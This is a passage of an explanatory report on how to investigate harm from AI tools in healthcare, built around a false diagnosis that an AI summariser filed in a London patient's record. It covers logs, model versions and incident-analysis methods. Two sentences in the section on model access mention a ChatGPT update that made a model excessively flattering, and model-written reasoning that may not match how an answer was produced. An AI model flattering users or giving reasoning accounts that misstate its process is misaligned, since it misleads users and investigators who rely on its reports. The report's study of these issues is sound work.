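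The evidence therefore better fits a weaker version of the moral crumple zone, in which people are willing to blame institutions and developers if asked about them, but nobody asks in a lawsuit against one clinician or an official statement about one summariser. It does not support the strongest version, in which the operator takes the blame so that nobody else has to.

### The case for holding individuals to account

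Some reviewers behave badly. A clerk who has plenty of time but approves a day's summaries without opening any of the letters, knowing that some summaries will be wrong, is taking a serious risk with other people's health. Treating this as a software flaw would be odd, and it would give colleagues who do check their letters reason to feel that their care counted for nothing.

In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis*, patients consistently said that medical decisions should remain a physician's responsibility. One said, "There has to be a physician behind it." The physicians in the study agreed that they were ultimately responsible, but pointed out that they don't control how the AI works. UVA Research News' *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI* (2026) summarises a similar argument by two physicians, Parsons and Rodman,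 that clinicians must remain accountable for treatment decisions because AI, however accurate it becomes, cannot accept risk on a patient's behalf or take responsibility for the outcome. Their argument is weaker for a clerk who files a summary, because the clerk isn't deciding anyone's treatment.

Sharing responsibility widely may also make everyone less careful. *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis* describes this concern, known as responsibility diffusion. When developers, organisations and clinicians share responsibility for a result, a clinician may feel less personally accountable and check the AI's advice less critically.

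Blaming "the system" can also become an excuse. If a practice says a system failure put a false diagnosis in a patient's record, but no one has the job of fixing it, the patient is no better off than if the practice had blamed "human error". But someone at Anima is presumably responsible for the save screen, and someone at the practice for deciding how many letters a summariser handles. These people can also be held to account, although they are harder to find than the person who pressed "save".

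### Just culture and the substitution test

Just culture is meant to keep staff accountable without punishing them for honest mistakes. In the version that David Marx popularised in American healthcare, the response depends on the behaviour, not the amount of harm, which should limit outcome bias. Staff who make a slip get support, and the organisation looks at what made the slip easy to make. Staff who gradually adopt a risky habit without recognising the danger get coaching. Only those who knowingly take a serious and unjustified risk face discipline. A summariser who stopped opening letters because the summaries were nearly always right would probably get coaching, and the practice would need to ask why the habit had seemed safe.

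The substitution test helps to sort these cases. The investigator asks whether a colleague with similar training and experience might well have done the same thing in those circumstances. If so, there is little reason to single anyone out. NHS Improvement's 2018 just culture guide adds two related questions: whether the person missed training that their peers received, and whether senior staff failed to supervise them as they normally should. The test helps counter the fundamental attribution error because it makes the investigator consider the situation.

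The question has to describe the circumstances realistically. "Would a colleague have filed a false diabetes diagnosis?" is likely to get the answer no. For the London summariser, the question should be whether a colleague who had noticed the error, started to correct it and then been interrupted might have saved the original by mistake. On Noble's account, the answer is probably yes. Nothing he said suggests that the summariser was reckless, and noticing the error suggests they were paying attention, so discipline would be hard to justify.

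The answer could change if every other summariser reopens a corrected file to check it, and this one had agreed to do so but never did. It could also change if there was no half-finished correction and the summariser had not read the summary, though the practice would still need to know whether colleagues with the same workload were reading theirs.

The practice could ask colleagues to repeat the task on test letters, with interruptions and without telling them what had gone wrong, but a small test could be misleading. Suppose every summariser loses one correction in 100 when saving. If three colleagues made ten corrections each, there would be a 74% chance of seeing no slips, and the practice might wrongly conclude that the original summariser was unusually careless. It would need about 300 corrections for a 95% chance of seeing even one slip. For rare slips, it makes more sense to ask whether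 anything in the work or the software would have stopped a colleague from making the same mistake.

Passing the test is evidence about the summariser but does not make the arrangement safe. An investigator can ask similar questions about people further from the error, such as whether another practice manager would have accepted the same save screen or whether another designer would have released it.

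The practice owes the patient an explanation however these questions are answered. It can tell him that it filed a false diagnosis under his name, what it has corrected, whom it has asked about the rest, and who will report back to him. It can do this before deciding whether the summariser did something wrong.

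## What evidence is needed to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision

Someone has to recognise that AI produced a false diagnosis before the practice can explain it to the patient. In the London case, the entry was labelled "generated by Annie AI". Without that label, the nurse and the patient would probably have assumed it was an ordinary filing mistake, and nobody would have thought to ask for the software's logs.

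### Recognising that AI was involved

Patients are often the ones who notice errors in AI scribes' notes. Stanciuc reports that the NHS in England uses 27 scribes, and that Healthwatch England wants staff to tell patients when a scribe is being used and give them the notes to check. This would help, but a patient who spots a false diagnosis may not know whether the software or the doctor introduced it.

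When HSSIB began its investigation of AI scribes, it warned that official reporting routes may miss AI-related incidents too. It also found that national literature and implementation work had focused more on efficiency than on safety. HSSIB will examine how scribes have contributed, or could contribute, to harm in acute hospital care for adults, using an analysis framework developed for AI systems in general. Its report is due in summer 2027.

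HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) calls for easy ways for patients and staff to raise concerns. It adds, correctly, that managing AI's safety is not the responsibility of any one organisation. Sharing that responsibility also makes patterns harder to see. If one clerk reports a wrong summary to the practice, another tells the supplier and a third tells the MHRA, each organisation may think it has an isolated case.

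The United States has a large public collection of reports on medical devices, but the reports on AI devices seldom establish what the AI did. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) analysed 943 reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received about AI devices between 2010 and 2023. Almost two-thirds concerned two products, a system for identifying microbes and a home blood glucose monitor. None of the 943 gave the location of the event, and 32% lacked its date, compared with 22% of reports on medical devices in general. Two reports recorded a death, but neither gave any reason to think the device had caused it.

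In a newer count, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* found at least 1,401 reports between 2021 and October 2025 about devices on the FDA's list of AI products. At least 115 of them (8%) mentioned a problem with software, algorithms or programming. The AI may have contributed to some of the others too, since the person reporting may not have known that the device used AI. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* has a lower total, 489 reports about 36 devices. Such counts depend on how researchers match reports to products. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* explains that device naming systems have no codes specific to AI, so its researchers had to screen reports by hand.

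A rise in reported problems after a company adds AI to a device is not enough to show that the AI caused them. In 2021, Acclarent added machine learning to a navigation system for sinus surgery. In the roughly three years before, the FDA had received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Since then, Reuters found, it has received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and adverse events. The system's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using the system when something went wrong. To determine whether the AI contributed, an investigator would need to know how many operations used the system before and after the change, and whether the AI feature was active in the ones that went wrong.

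Sometimes only the manufacturer can find out what went wrong. Babic and colleagues describe a patient whose heart-scan analysis came back negative in January 2019 and who later needed urgent catheterisation. The company traced the mistake to one of its analysts, not to the software. Manufacturers' reports get so little oversight that regulators and researchers mostly have to accept such findings without verifying them.

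### What to collect, and who holds it

A team that suspects an AI error will need evidence from several organisations. *After harm involving AI* (Johnston, Adams and Kalra, 2026), a letter to a medical journal, takes up the safety researcher Carl Macrae's argument that an analysis must combine six kinds of evidence: clinical, experiential, management, organisational, technical and regulatory. The table lists records of these kinds for a document tool or an AI scribe.

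| Evidence | Question it answers | Usual holder |
|---|---|---|
| Input: the letter or recording, the instructions to the model, and any patient data sent with them | What was the AI working from? | The provider has the letter; the supplier has the rest. |
| Output as displayed | What did the reviewer see? | Supplier |
| Model version and settings | Which software produced the output, and had it changed recently? | Supplier, or the company whose model it uses |
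| Interface state | Which warnings, buttons and drafts were on the screen? | Supplier |
| Edit history and time on screen | What did the reviewer open, change and save? | Supplier, sometimes the provider |
| Patient record | What was true, and where did the error go next? | Provider and any service it shared the record with |
| Staffing and workload | How much time and help did the reviewer have? | Provider |
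| Procurement and validation files | What did the buyer and the supplier know about the risk? | Provider, supplier and regulator |

Evidence about what staff experienced comes mostly from interviews. Files are unlikely to record that the summariser was saving the summary while a colleague asked them a question, or that staff had stopped reporting errors because nobody replied.

An investigator needs the recording or transcript of a consultation because some errors and omissions in an AI scribe's note cannot be detected from the note alone. *One note in three*, an audit of three commercial scribes, found that two of them had recorded physical examinations in their notes of telephone calls. On one call, the clinician said that they would normally examine the patient at that point but could not. The note still has a physical-examination section describing the patient's rash, and somebody who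 read only the note would have no reason to doubt it. If the provider has deleted the recording and the transcript, the investigator can compare the note only with people's memories.

The input also includes whatever the software adds to the letter or recording. The scribes in the audit received no patient record, and invented patient identities were among their more common failures. A similar gap could explain the invented hospital in the London summary, so an investigator would want to know whether Annie had the patient's real details when writing it.

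An investigator who has both the displayed output and the final record can see which AI errors passed human review. *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) cites a study of 16 primary-care clinics in Kenya, in which reviewers found actively harmful AI recommendations in 115 of 1,469 consultations. The final documentation included 67 of them. If the clinics had kept only the final notes, nobody could have counted the other 48. To learn whether any of the 67 hurt a patient, investigators would have to follow the record further. In *AI Scribe Safety*, Sorin and Klang (2026) want researchers to trace errors from the AI's draft to the signed note, and from there into referrals, orders, registries and other AI tools' summaries.

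The supplier may have more data on how staff review notes than their employer does. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes, and the supplier provided the figure for how much of the text they edited. If a log shows that a summariser had a summary open for eight seconds, they may have approved it unread, but the investigator should first check how long colleagues usually take with a short letter. If the summary was open for ten minutes, the summariser may have read it carefully or been on a long phone call. Detailed logs also make it easier to blame the reviewer, unless the investigation collects equally detailed evidence about workload and software.

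Even the version number can be hard to get. None of the three scribes in the audit provided a version identifier, so the researchers could record only the dates on which they collected the notes. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of radiology AI devices in which 44.9% had gone through version updates. A supplier's change log could show whether errors began after an update.

Some of this evidence may soon be deleted. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) gives the example of the AI company Anthropic, which at the time kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and let approved customers arrange for it to store nothing. It is not known which model Annie uses or how long Anima keeps its logs. But a false diagnosis can go unnoticed in a record until the next annual screening invitation, by which time a log kept for 30 days will probably have been deleted.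 The paper recommends a default retention period that developers can extend if an investigation begins, and longer storage where incidents are more likely or could be more severe. A practice that discovers an AI error should therefore ask the supplier to preserve the logs before it starts interviewing anyone.

### Why replaying a case may not reproduce the error

One way to test an AI tool is to give it the same letter again. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* distinguishes repeatability, which is agreement between outputs under identical conditions, from reproducibility, which is agreement under conditions that differ in specified ways, such as a different user. The test depends on both properties, and language models can fall short on both.

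Rerunning a prompt may not reproduce the original output, partly because a language model picks each word at random from a set of likely ones. A setting called temperature controls how much chance is involved. At zero, the model should always pick the most likely word, but its outputs can still vary. *GYROval* (2026), a paper on measuring cultural values in language models, cites a test by Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company. The lab ran a large model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different outputs. The outputs varied because of how servers process requests in batches, and with software that removed this effect, all 1,000 were the same. An investigator testing a hosted tool cannot control which batch their request joins.

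Small differences in the input can also change the output. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), researchers repeated identical prompts to GPT-4o mini at temperature zero, and the number of distinct outputs was about 24% of the number of runs. When they altered the prompts, it rose to 57%. An investigator who retypes or rescans a letter is therefore no longer testing the original input.

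The model may change within a few months. *Diagnostic Performance and Workup Efficiency of Large Language Models in Secondary Hypertension* reports that its researchers chose not to repeat their February 2026 queries several months later because they could not have told model updates from random variation. Some suppliers offer a "seed", which is supposed to fix the random choices, and a "system fingerprint", which identifies the configuration. *A review for navigating the trade-offs* reports that studies still got different responses with them, and suggests running the model locally, locking its version and logging every input. A general practice can't do this with a supplier's hosted tool, though the supplier could do some of it.

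An AI tool can reverse its medical advice when asked the same question again. In *Variation in Large Language Model Recommendations in Challenging Inpatient Management Scenarios*, Landon, Savage and colleagues (2025) put four hospital dilemmas to six AI tools, five times each. One dilemma was whether to restart a blood thinner before sending home a patient just treated for a bleeding ulcer. Two of the tools each advised against it in three runs and for it in two. Suppose a doctor had followed the minority answer and the patient bled again. An investigator who repeated the question once would probably get the opposite advice, and might wrongly conclude that the doctor had ignored the AI. The tools date from spring 2025. The researchers also chose dilemmas with no single right answer, so an AI summary of a plain letter should vary less in substance.

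Replay is more useful when the investigator has the original output. *NovaFabric* (2026) describes a recorder for AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with some independence. The recorder is not guaranteed to reproduce a hosted model's answers exactly, but it can run the original command again and supply the recorded answers, so that the rest of the software behaves as if the model had just given them. In the London case, an investigator could similarly load the false summary into a test copy of the software, start correcting it, switch to another task and then try to save. This would test the save step without requiring Annie to make the same mistake again.

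### Asking how often the error happens

If an output depends partly on chance, "why did the AI write this?" may have no satisfying answer. Investigators can often learn more by asking how often the AI produces such an output, and with which inputs. Babic and colleagues show why a single case can be uninformative. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, nobody can tell from that case whether the device malfunctioned. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly wrong.

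A single false diagnosis in a summary is an error, but repeated runs on the same letter can suggest what kind of error it is. If most runs produce the diagnosis, something in the letter or in the instructions to the model is probably responsible. If 2 runs out of 100 produce it, the tool makes this mistake occasionally, and the practice should expect it again.

If the error never appears when an investigator reruns the model, the model may have changed, the input may not be the same, or the error may be rare. A small test can easily miss a rare error, as it can with slips by staff. An investigator would need about 150 runs for a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs in 1 run out of 50.

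The next step is to vary the input. For the London summary, an investigator could try other tonsillitis letters, then letters with missing pages, blank fields or a placeholder address, changing one feature at a time. If diabetes and angina appear in the summaries mainly when the page is nearly blank, the supplier has a specific fault to fix.

These results need to be compared case by case because averages can hide the differences. *Evaluation of a large language model for clinician-facing preoperative cost-communication preparation* reports three runs with similar overall performance, yet any two of them disagreed on 14 to 20 of 408 classifications (3.4% to 4.9%). A supplier could truthfully say that its tool was as accurate as before, even though one patient's summary had changed from right to wrong.

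These tests measure what the tool does with the chosen inputs. To estimate how many false summaries are already in patients' records, the practice would have to check a sample of those records against the original letters.

### Reconstructing the decision without opening the model

Johnston and colleagues think investigators can explain harm involving AI without examining every internal computation. When investigating human error, they do not normally have full access to a clinician's thoughts, so they reconstruct the clinician's decisions from the available evidence. Johnston and colleagues suggest that the same approach should work for a clinician and an AI tool together. The investigation would use the revised London Protocol to follow the patient's journey and establish how the tool, the staff and the setting worked together at the time, including how the tool's output entered the decision.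 This may require new duties to log, keep and share evidence, but in their view not a separate kind of investigation.

The letter contains no worked case, but Babic and colleagues give a hypothetical example where the model's internals might matter. They imagine a skin-cancer tool that relies mainly on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin, so it is far more likely to misclassify harmless moles as cancer in paler patients. Suppose a dermatologist accepts one of these false alarms and the patient has unnecessary surgery. Following the patient's journey would show what the tool displayed, how rushed the clinic was and why the dermatologist agreed. It could lead to a sensible change, such as a second opinion before surgery, but the tool would go on misclassifying moles.

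Investigators could still discover the fault from outside. They could compare similar patients with different skin tones, or edit a photograph to darken the skin while leaving the mole unchanged, and see whether the result changes to harmless. But they would have to suspect contrast before they could test it. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced the model, might lead them to suspect it. In *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, Berz (2026) recommends such tools to help doctors question individual results, and likewise thinks they can do so without full access to the algorithm. Once the fault was found, only the developer could retrain the model.

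The proposal therefore works well for explaining how a wrong output reached a patient, but less well for removing a fault inside the model. Johnston and colleagues ask for "sufficient evidence to explain how and why it happened", which could include experiments like the edited photograph. They don't say how a team would know when it had enough. For sufficiently severe incidents, Ezell and colleagues would let investigators examine the model itself under secure arrangements, such as supervised access on the developer's premises.

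Full access does not guarantee an explanation either. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made one of its ChatGPT models excessively flattering. The company had all the training records, but it could say only that several changes that had each looked beneficial might have caused the problem together. Some models also write out their reasoning before they answer. Ezell and colleagues warn that this text does not always match the reasoning that produced the answer, so an investigator who takes it at face value could be misled.

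### The records that would settle the London case

Most of the open questions about the London patient concern documents and software, and investigators could answer them without examining Annie's internal workings. The table lists the likely holders of this evidence.

| Open question | Evidence that could settle it | Likely holder |
|---|---|---|
| Which document did Annie summarise? | The original file, and the logs of its arrival and of how the software matched it to the patient | Practice and Anima |
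| How did angina and diabetes get into the summary? | The full input, the unedited output and the model version | Anima |
| Had the summariser started a correction? | Saved drafts and the edit history, with times | Anima |
| Why could the original replace the correction? | The software version in use that day, tested with the stored summary | Anima |
| What was the distraction, and how heavy was the workload? | An interview, the rota, phone records and the queue of letters | Practice |
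| Did the false diagnosis cause the invitation? | The date the diagnosis entered the record, and the screening service's reason for inviting him | Practice and screening service |
| Was it a one-off? | A search of other patients' records for "456 Care Road", and a check of other summaries from the same period | Practice, and Anima for its other customers |

The original file is the best place to start, because it would show whether Annie summarised the wrong document or made the contents up. If the file is an ordinary letter about tonsillitis, the repeated runs are then worth doing.

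The address search is probably the easiest test on the list. Finding a second patient with a letter from "Health City" would show that the case was not a one-off. Finding none would be weaker evidence that it was, because another false summary might name a different hospital or a real one.

The edit history matters most for the summariser, because a timestamped, half-finished draft would support Noble's account and give the practice reason to examine the save step. If the history shows no changes, the practice should check whether the software records unsaved changes before doubting the account.

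### Confidential and missing records

Anima probably holds most of this evidence, and it did not answer Nolan's questions. Suppliers can have legitimate reasons for withholding records, such as other patients' privacy or trade secrets. According to Reuters, trade-secret redactions are one reason the FDA's public reports are hard to interpret. Two patients who had strokes after sinus surgery are suing over the navigation system. Court protective orders kept Reuters from seeing the surgeon's records in one case and supporting material in the other.

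The device maker Medtronic told Reuters that it had reviewed all 16 reports that its AI heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, and had concluded that the device missed only one abnormal rhythm. It attributed some of the other reports to problems with displaying data. Medtronic may well be right, but nobody outside the company can check its conclusion because it declined to explain fully what had gone wrong in each case.

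Confidentiality is a better reason for limiting who sees a record than for withholding it from everyone. Ezell and colleagues suggest putting redacted logs in the incident report and giving investigators fuller logs on request. Much of the evidence needed in the London case is not commercially sensitive. The original letter, the time of each save and a version number would reveal very little about how Annie works.

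If a record no longer exists, a court may be able to draw an adverse inference, which means treating its absence as evidence against the party that should have kept it. Berz gives two English examples. In *Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet*, an employer had not carried out compulsory noise assessments, so the court viewed the worker's evidence more favourably and the employer's with scepticism. In *Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan*, a call log was missing, but the court declined to draw the inference the claimant wanted because nobody had a duty to preserve the log.

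Berz argues that the principle should extend to AI in healthcare. If a provider uses an opaque system and fails to keep its outputs or any record of how staff weighed them, the provider should not benefit from the missing evidence. The argument is strongest where the law requires the records. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. This requirement does not bind a London practice, and a 2026 amendment has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 at the earliest (The National Law Review, July 2026).

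The inference from a missing record does not formally shift the burden of proof, and an AI error does not by itself show negligence, since well-tested systems also make mistakes. The inference is strongest against a party that controlled the missing record. If a patient sues the practice but the supplier deleted the log, the practice can reply that it never had the log, and the inference may not help the patient.

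A practice can prevent much of this by buying the tool under a contract that requires the supplier to keep the input, the displayed output, the version number and the edit history, and to release them after an incident. For a tool that writes diagnoses into records, a retention period of more than a year would make sense, because a mistake like the London one may not be noticed until the next annual screening letter arrives.

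## Methods that analyse the whole system

Investigators have to combine letters, logs and interviews to explain an incident, and the method they choose affects what they find. For about two decades the NHS mostly used root cause analysis (RCA). In August 2022 NHS England published the Patient Safety Incident Response Framework (PSIRF), which replaced routine RCA with methods that examine how the parts of a system affect one another.

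### Why NHS England moved away from RCA

NHS England's *Guide to responding proportionately to patient safety incidents* (2025) explains the change. NHS England accepts that the designers of RCA meant it to look beyond individual fault, but says that in practice it "prompts simple linear cause-and-effect analysis" and has not produced the benefits the NHS needed. NHS England cites the critique by Peerally and colleagues as evidence. It mainly criticises how teams use RCA, rather than what a skilled team could do with it.

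Under PSIRF, investigators look for several interacting contributory factors instead of a root cause, and they treat an individual's actions as one part of the system. The framework is based on the idea that safety is emergent, which means it comes from interactions between components and not from any single one. For example, a careful summariser and a fairly accurate AI tool can still produce a false record if the screen between them makes it easy to save the wrong version.

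PSIRF also changed how organisations choose what to investigate. Each one publishes a plan for the next 12 to 18 months, based on its own incidents, complaints and improvement work. Some events still require a full investigation, including deaths that were more likely than not due to problems in care. Otherwise the organisation can decide, and NHS England would rather it spent money on fixing problems it already understands well than on investigating them. Nobody understands the causes of the London case, which under PSIRF is a good reason to investigate it. An organisation that went by harm alone would probably have ignored the case, because it caused no physical harm.

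The national methods vary in depth. In a swarm huddle, staff gather at the scene as soon as possible to work out what happened. In an after action review, they discuss how events differed from what they expected. A multidisciplinary review suits older incidents that staff may not remember well, and a patient safety incident investigation is the most thorough. NHS England wants staff to combine these methods with a study of everyday work, including how people adjust to changing demands. The London practice may not have had to follow PSIRF, but it could have used any of these methods. A huddle might have come too late to establish much about the save, because the nurse found the false entry only after the screening letter had gone out.

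### SEIPS and the London case

NHS England based all its national PSIRF tools on SEIPS, the Systems Engineering Initiative for Patient Safety, though organisations may use another systems framework if they train staff in it. SEIPS divides a work system into six elements: people, tasks, tools and technology, the organisation, the internal environment (the physical workplace) and the external environment (such as regulators and suppliers). Together, these elements shape how people work, which affects outcomes for patients and staff. People then adapt to those outcomes, sometimes in ways that create new risks.

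SEIPS is a framework rather than a fixed procedure. An investigator would usually describe the work as staff actually do it, go through the six elements, and then look for combinations that made the incident more likely. The result is a description of the work system and its interactions. The table is a partial description of this kind for the London case.

| Element | Reported | Inferred | Unknown |
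|---|---|---|---|
| People | A medical summariser spotted the mistake. | They meant to file a corrected version. | Their training, experience and tiredness |
| Tasks | A human must review every document before anyone acts on it or files it. | Correcting and saving were separate steps. | How many letters they had to process, and how quickly |
| Tools and technology | Annie generated the false summary, and the summariser saved the original version. | The original was still available after editing began. | What the screen showed, and whether it gave a warning |
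| Organisation | The practice made "limited use of supervised AI". | It relied on one person's review to stop this error. | How it tested the tool and planned the workload |
| Internal environment | The summariser got distracted. | The workplace did not protect reviewers from every interruption. | What the distraction was |
| External environment | Annie was a Class I device, and Noble called Anima "NHS-approved". | The arrangements depended heavily on human review. | What the approval covered, and where the source document came from |

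The reported entries come from Nolan, who relied on Noble's account for several of them. The inferences are modest, but an investigator would still need to check them. For instance, the original version might have been unavailable on the editing screen until the program reloaded.

After filling in the boxes, the analyst still has to examine how the entries interact, because the interactions matter most. An interruption is harmless if the software keeps the correction, and software that keeps two versions may be safe in a quiet office where one person finishes each letter before opening the next.

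Anima's documentation provides two leads for the tools row. Anima's *Release notes* (2024) for July state that Annie "should no longer suggest sample tasks" when a document does not define any. The invented "Health Hospital" also looks like sample content, but the fix concerned tasks, not summaries, so the two may be unrelated. The *Release notes* (2024) also state that Anima redesigned the document page in October. It is not known whether the London save came before or after the redesign, so an investigator who tested the present screen could be testing the wrong design.

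### The London Protocol

The London Protocol covers a similar range of factors but has a more definite procedure. Vincent, Adams and colleagues (2024) set out the new edition in *Systems Analysis of Clinical Incidents*, and Vincent, Irving and colleagues (2025) described its development in *Systems analysis of clinical incidents*, published in *BMJ Quality & Safety*. They avoid the term "root cause analysis" because it suggests that an incident has only one or a few causes and that the main purpose of the analysis is to look back. They see an incident as a way to find weaknesses in the healthcare system that might harm other patients.

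Its model of causation comes from the psychologist James Reason. In this model, organisational conditions make front-line mistakes more likely, and safeguards sometimes fail to stop the consequences. Vincent and colleagues call the mistakes "care management problems", a more neutral term that also covers lapses lasting for hours. Investigators identify these problems, assess the safeguards, then work back to contributory factors at eight levels. The previous framework had seven levels, and the extra one reflects the growing importance of devices, digital applications and AI.

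The protocol separates safeguards from contributory factors, which is useful when a reviewer has approved an AI error. Human review is a safeguard because a practice introduces it specifically to stop errors, while workload is a contributory factor because it influences everything the staff do. Investigators can then ask what the review was supposed to stop and how far it succeeded. In the London case, the review partly worked because the summariser noticed the false summary.

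The review team starts by supporting the patient, family and staff. It then sets the limits of the investigation, collects documents, observes the workplace and interviews those involved, usually for 20 to 30 minutes each. From this the team builds a chronology and lists what went well and what went wrong. It words each problem specifically, as in "surgeon not informed of patient's latex allergy" rather than "poor communication". In the London case, the team could write "The summariser saved the uncorrected version after starting to correct it", which describes the problem without judging anyone. "Poor checking" would be too vague and probably wrong.

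After working through all eight levels, the team consults the research literature, since other investigators may already have found the usual causes and tried some remedies. The team then writes an action plan and a report that takes 20 to 30 minutes to read and understand. The new edition also covers what happened after the incident. For example, the London investigators would have to find out who explained the false diagnosis to the patient and whether anyone supported the summariser.

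### AcciMap

*What do applications of system thinking analysis methods tell us* (2019) describes four systems methods as widely used in safety research, including AcciMap and CAST. The Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen developed AcciMap. He noticed that people try to save effort while organisations try to save money. Each decision can be sensible locally, but together these decisions move the work closer to the limit of what is safe, until an ordinary event causes an accident.

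A fall in the time spent on each document could be a sign of this drift. In a customer story, Anima (2025) reports that the average fell from 4 minutes 24 seconds to 2 minutes 3 seconds after a three-month trial, and later to under a minute in the best month. Staff may have become better at using the tool, or they may have been checking less, and the times alone are not enough to tell which.

Extra safeguards can hide the drift. Wong and Pawlicki point out that when a backup stops an accident, people rarely notice that the main safeguard failed. If summarisers quietly correct every false diagnosis, their managers may think the AI is more reliable than it is and give them more letters to review.

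The standard AcciMap is a diagram with six levels, from equipment and surroundings at the bottom, through clinical work and management, to regulators and government at the top. The latest guidelines have ten steps. Investigators define the scope, collect data and adapt the levels to the incident, adding levels if the scope requires it. They then draw an "ActorMap" of the people and organisations with safety responsibilities at each level, and set out the flow of events. Next they identify the contributing factors, place them on the levels and connect them with arrows. Finally, they review the diagram and ask subject experts to check it. The procedure has no separate step for recommending changes, so the team has to add one.

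In healthcare, researchers have used AcciMap to study incidents including medication errors and treatment of the wrong patient. They found factors well above the front line, such as organisations that tolerated missing identity checks or had no effective process for responding to national safety alerts.

An AcciMap of the London case would put Annie and the save screen at the bottom, the summariser's review above them, and the practice's decisions about staffing and procurement above that. Annie's registration as a low-risk device would go on the regulators' level. The top level should not include the 10-Year Health Plan, which sets out the government's ambition for the NHS to lead other health systems in using AI. The government published the plan in July 2025, almost certainly too late for it to have contributed to the false entry. NHS England's warning about unapproved AI software came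 only a month before the plan and specifically concerned ambient voice technology. Influence from the upper levels is hard to verify, so investigators should at least check the dates before drawing an arrow.

### CAST

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST). CAST treats accidents as failures of control. A controller is any person or automated system whose decisions affect a process. To keep the process safe, a controller needs a suitable goal, the ability to act, an accurate picture of the situation, and feedback to keep that picture up to date. An accident can happen even when every component works as its designers intended.

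Investigators first collect the basic facts, then draw the control structure, a diagram of who controls what and what feedback they receive. They analyse each controller, starting with those closest to the physical process, and explain why its actions made sense at the time. Then they look for weaknesses that affect several controllers and design an improvement programme.

Wong and Pawlicki summarise a CAST analysis of a breast cancer treatment in which the software had loaded the wrong reference image for positioning the patient. The radiation therapists noticed a discrepancy after the first beam, but it was below the threshold for action. They also expected the system to switch off the beam if the patient was too far out of position. They checked the board supporting her, found nothing wrong and gave the second beam. One of them saw only afterwards that the wrong reference image was open.

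The therapists' decision to continue was reasonable given what they knew. The analysis also covered the treatment planner, the department manager and the manufacturers. It found that similar incidents had occurred at other centres in the same organisation, but that staff had not discussed them widely. An investigation that ended with "the therapists used the wrong reference" would have missed this.

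### One control loop for the summariser

The same approach can explain the save in London from the summariser's point of view. The table covers one loop, in which the summariser acts on the patient's record and reads the result from the screen.

| Part of the loop | The summariser's situation | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | File an accurate summary with the right codes. | Inferred from Noble's description of the review |
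| What they controlled | The edits and the decision to save, but not Annie's draft or the design of the screen | Partly reported, partly inferred |
| What the screen told them | Perhaps only that the document was saved | Unknown |
| What they believed they had saved | The corrected version | Inferred from Noble's word "inadvertently" |

Anima's *Release notes* (2024) for May define the status "Saved" to mean that a document is in the patient's record, and do not mention versions. If the London summariser saw only this status on the screen, it would have been accurate whichever version they had filed. Somebody who sees "Saved" just after correcting a summary has good reason to assume the correction was filed and open the next letter.

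The summariser may have returned from the distraction thinking they had already saved the correction, or may have mistaken the original for the edited version. An investigator would probably learn more by asking them to repeat the steps on the screen they used that day than by asking why they were distracted.

All three chains of whys in the London case were about how the false entry got into the record, not why it stayed there. The summariser already knew the diagnosis was false, so they would probably have removed it within minutes if the software had shown them what they had filed. Another remedy would therefore be to display the filed version after each save, or to list any document where somebody started a correction but did not save it. An investigator could find this remedy by starting a new chain with "why did nobody notice?", but the five whys would not prompt them to. In CAST, the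 investigator has to consider the feedback to every controller.

In the next loop up, the company and the practice's managers could receive feedback that wrongly suggests the review went well. In a customer story, Anima used the number of codes that coders changed as a sign of the AI's reliability. If the company compares Annie's suggestions with the version that staff save, it would count the London summary as a draft that needed no changes. A list of completed documents could give the practice's managers the same false reassurance.

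Anima now offers a warning that could interrupt the summariser's loop. According to Anima's *High impact code warnings*, an undated help page, a practice can list codes that need confirmation when Annie has added them. If diabetes had been on the list, the warning would have surprised a summariser who thought they had deleted the code. But the practice has to switch the feature on and list the codes itself, and a false sentence without a listed code would not trigger the warning. Anima's *Release notes* (2025) for November describe another safeguard, a "Queued to save" status for documents that staff save in the background. Staff can open these documents and cancel the save before they reach the record. Anima does not connect either change with the London case.

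Feedback can also mislead the next person who reads the record. In June 2025, Anima's *Release notes* (2025) announced that notes generated by Annie would be labelled "initially generated by Annie AI and reviewed". On a summary saved by mistake, the same label would be literally true but could make a nurse less likely to question the diagnosis.

Designers can use the same theory before anything goes wrong. Hagiwara, Fitch and Trapp (2026) did this for diagnostic software in *Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems*, using a related method called System-Theoretic Process Analysis. They considered how each action by the clinician or the software could be unsafe if taken, omitted or mistimed. For a save button, the obvious cases are saving the wrong version, not saving a correction, and saving before the correction is complete. Their analysis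 left out data quality and faults in the algorithm, so it would not have explained Annie's false summary.

### A morbidity and mortality review for AI

Hospitals have long held morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians discuss deaths and complications to learn from them. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) adapts the idea to AI errors and near misses. Its framework covers tools that staff use inside healthcare institutions, including unapproved consumer chatbots, but not patients' own use of AI.

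A review starts when a clinician, an audit or a monitoring system detects a possible problem. Staff complete an intake form, preserve the evidence and pass the case to a group from several professions. Eight of the form's 12 fields identify the case, the source of the report, the setting, the tool and the user's role, and describe the clinical context, the input and the output. The other four cover the output that would have been safe, the observed failure, the potential harm and any supporting literature.

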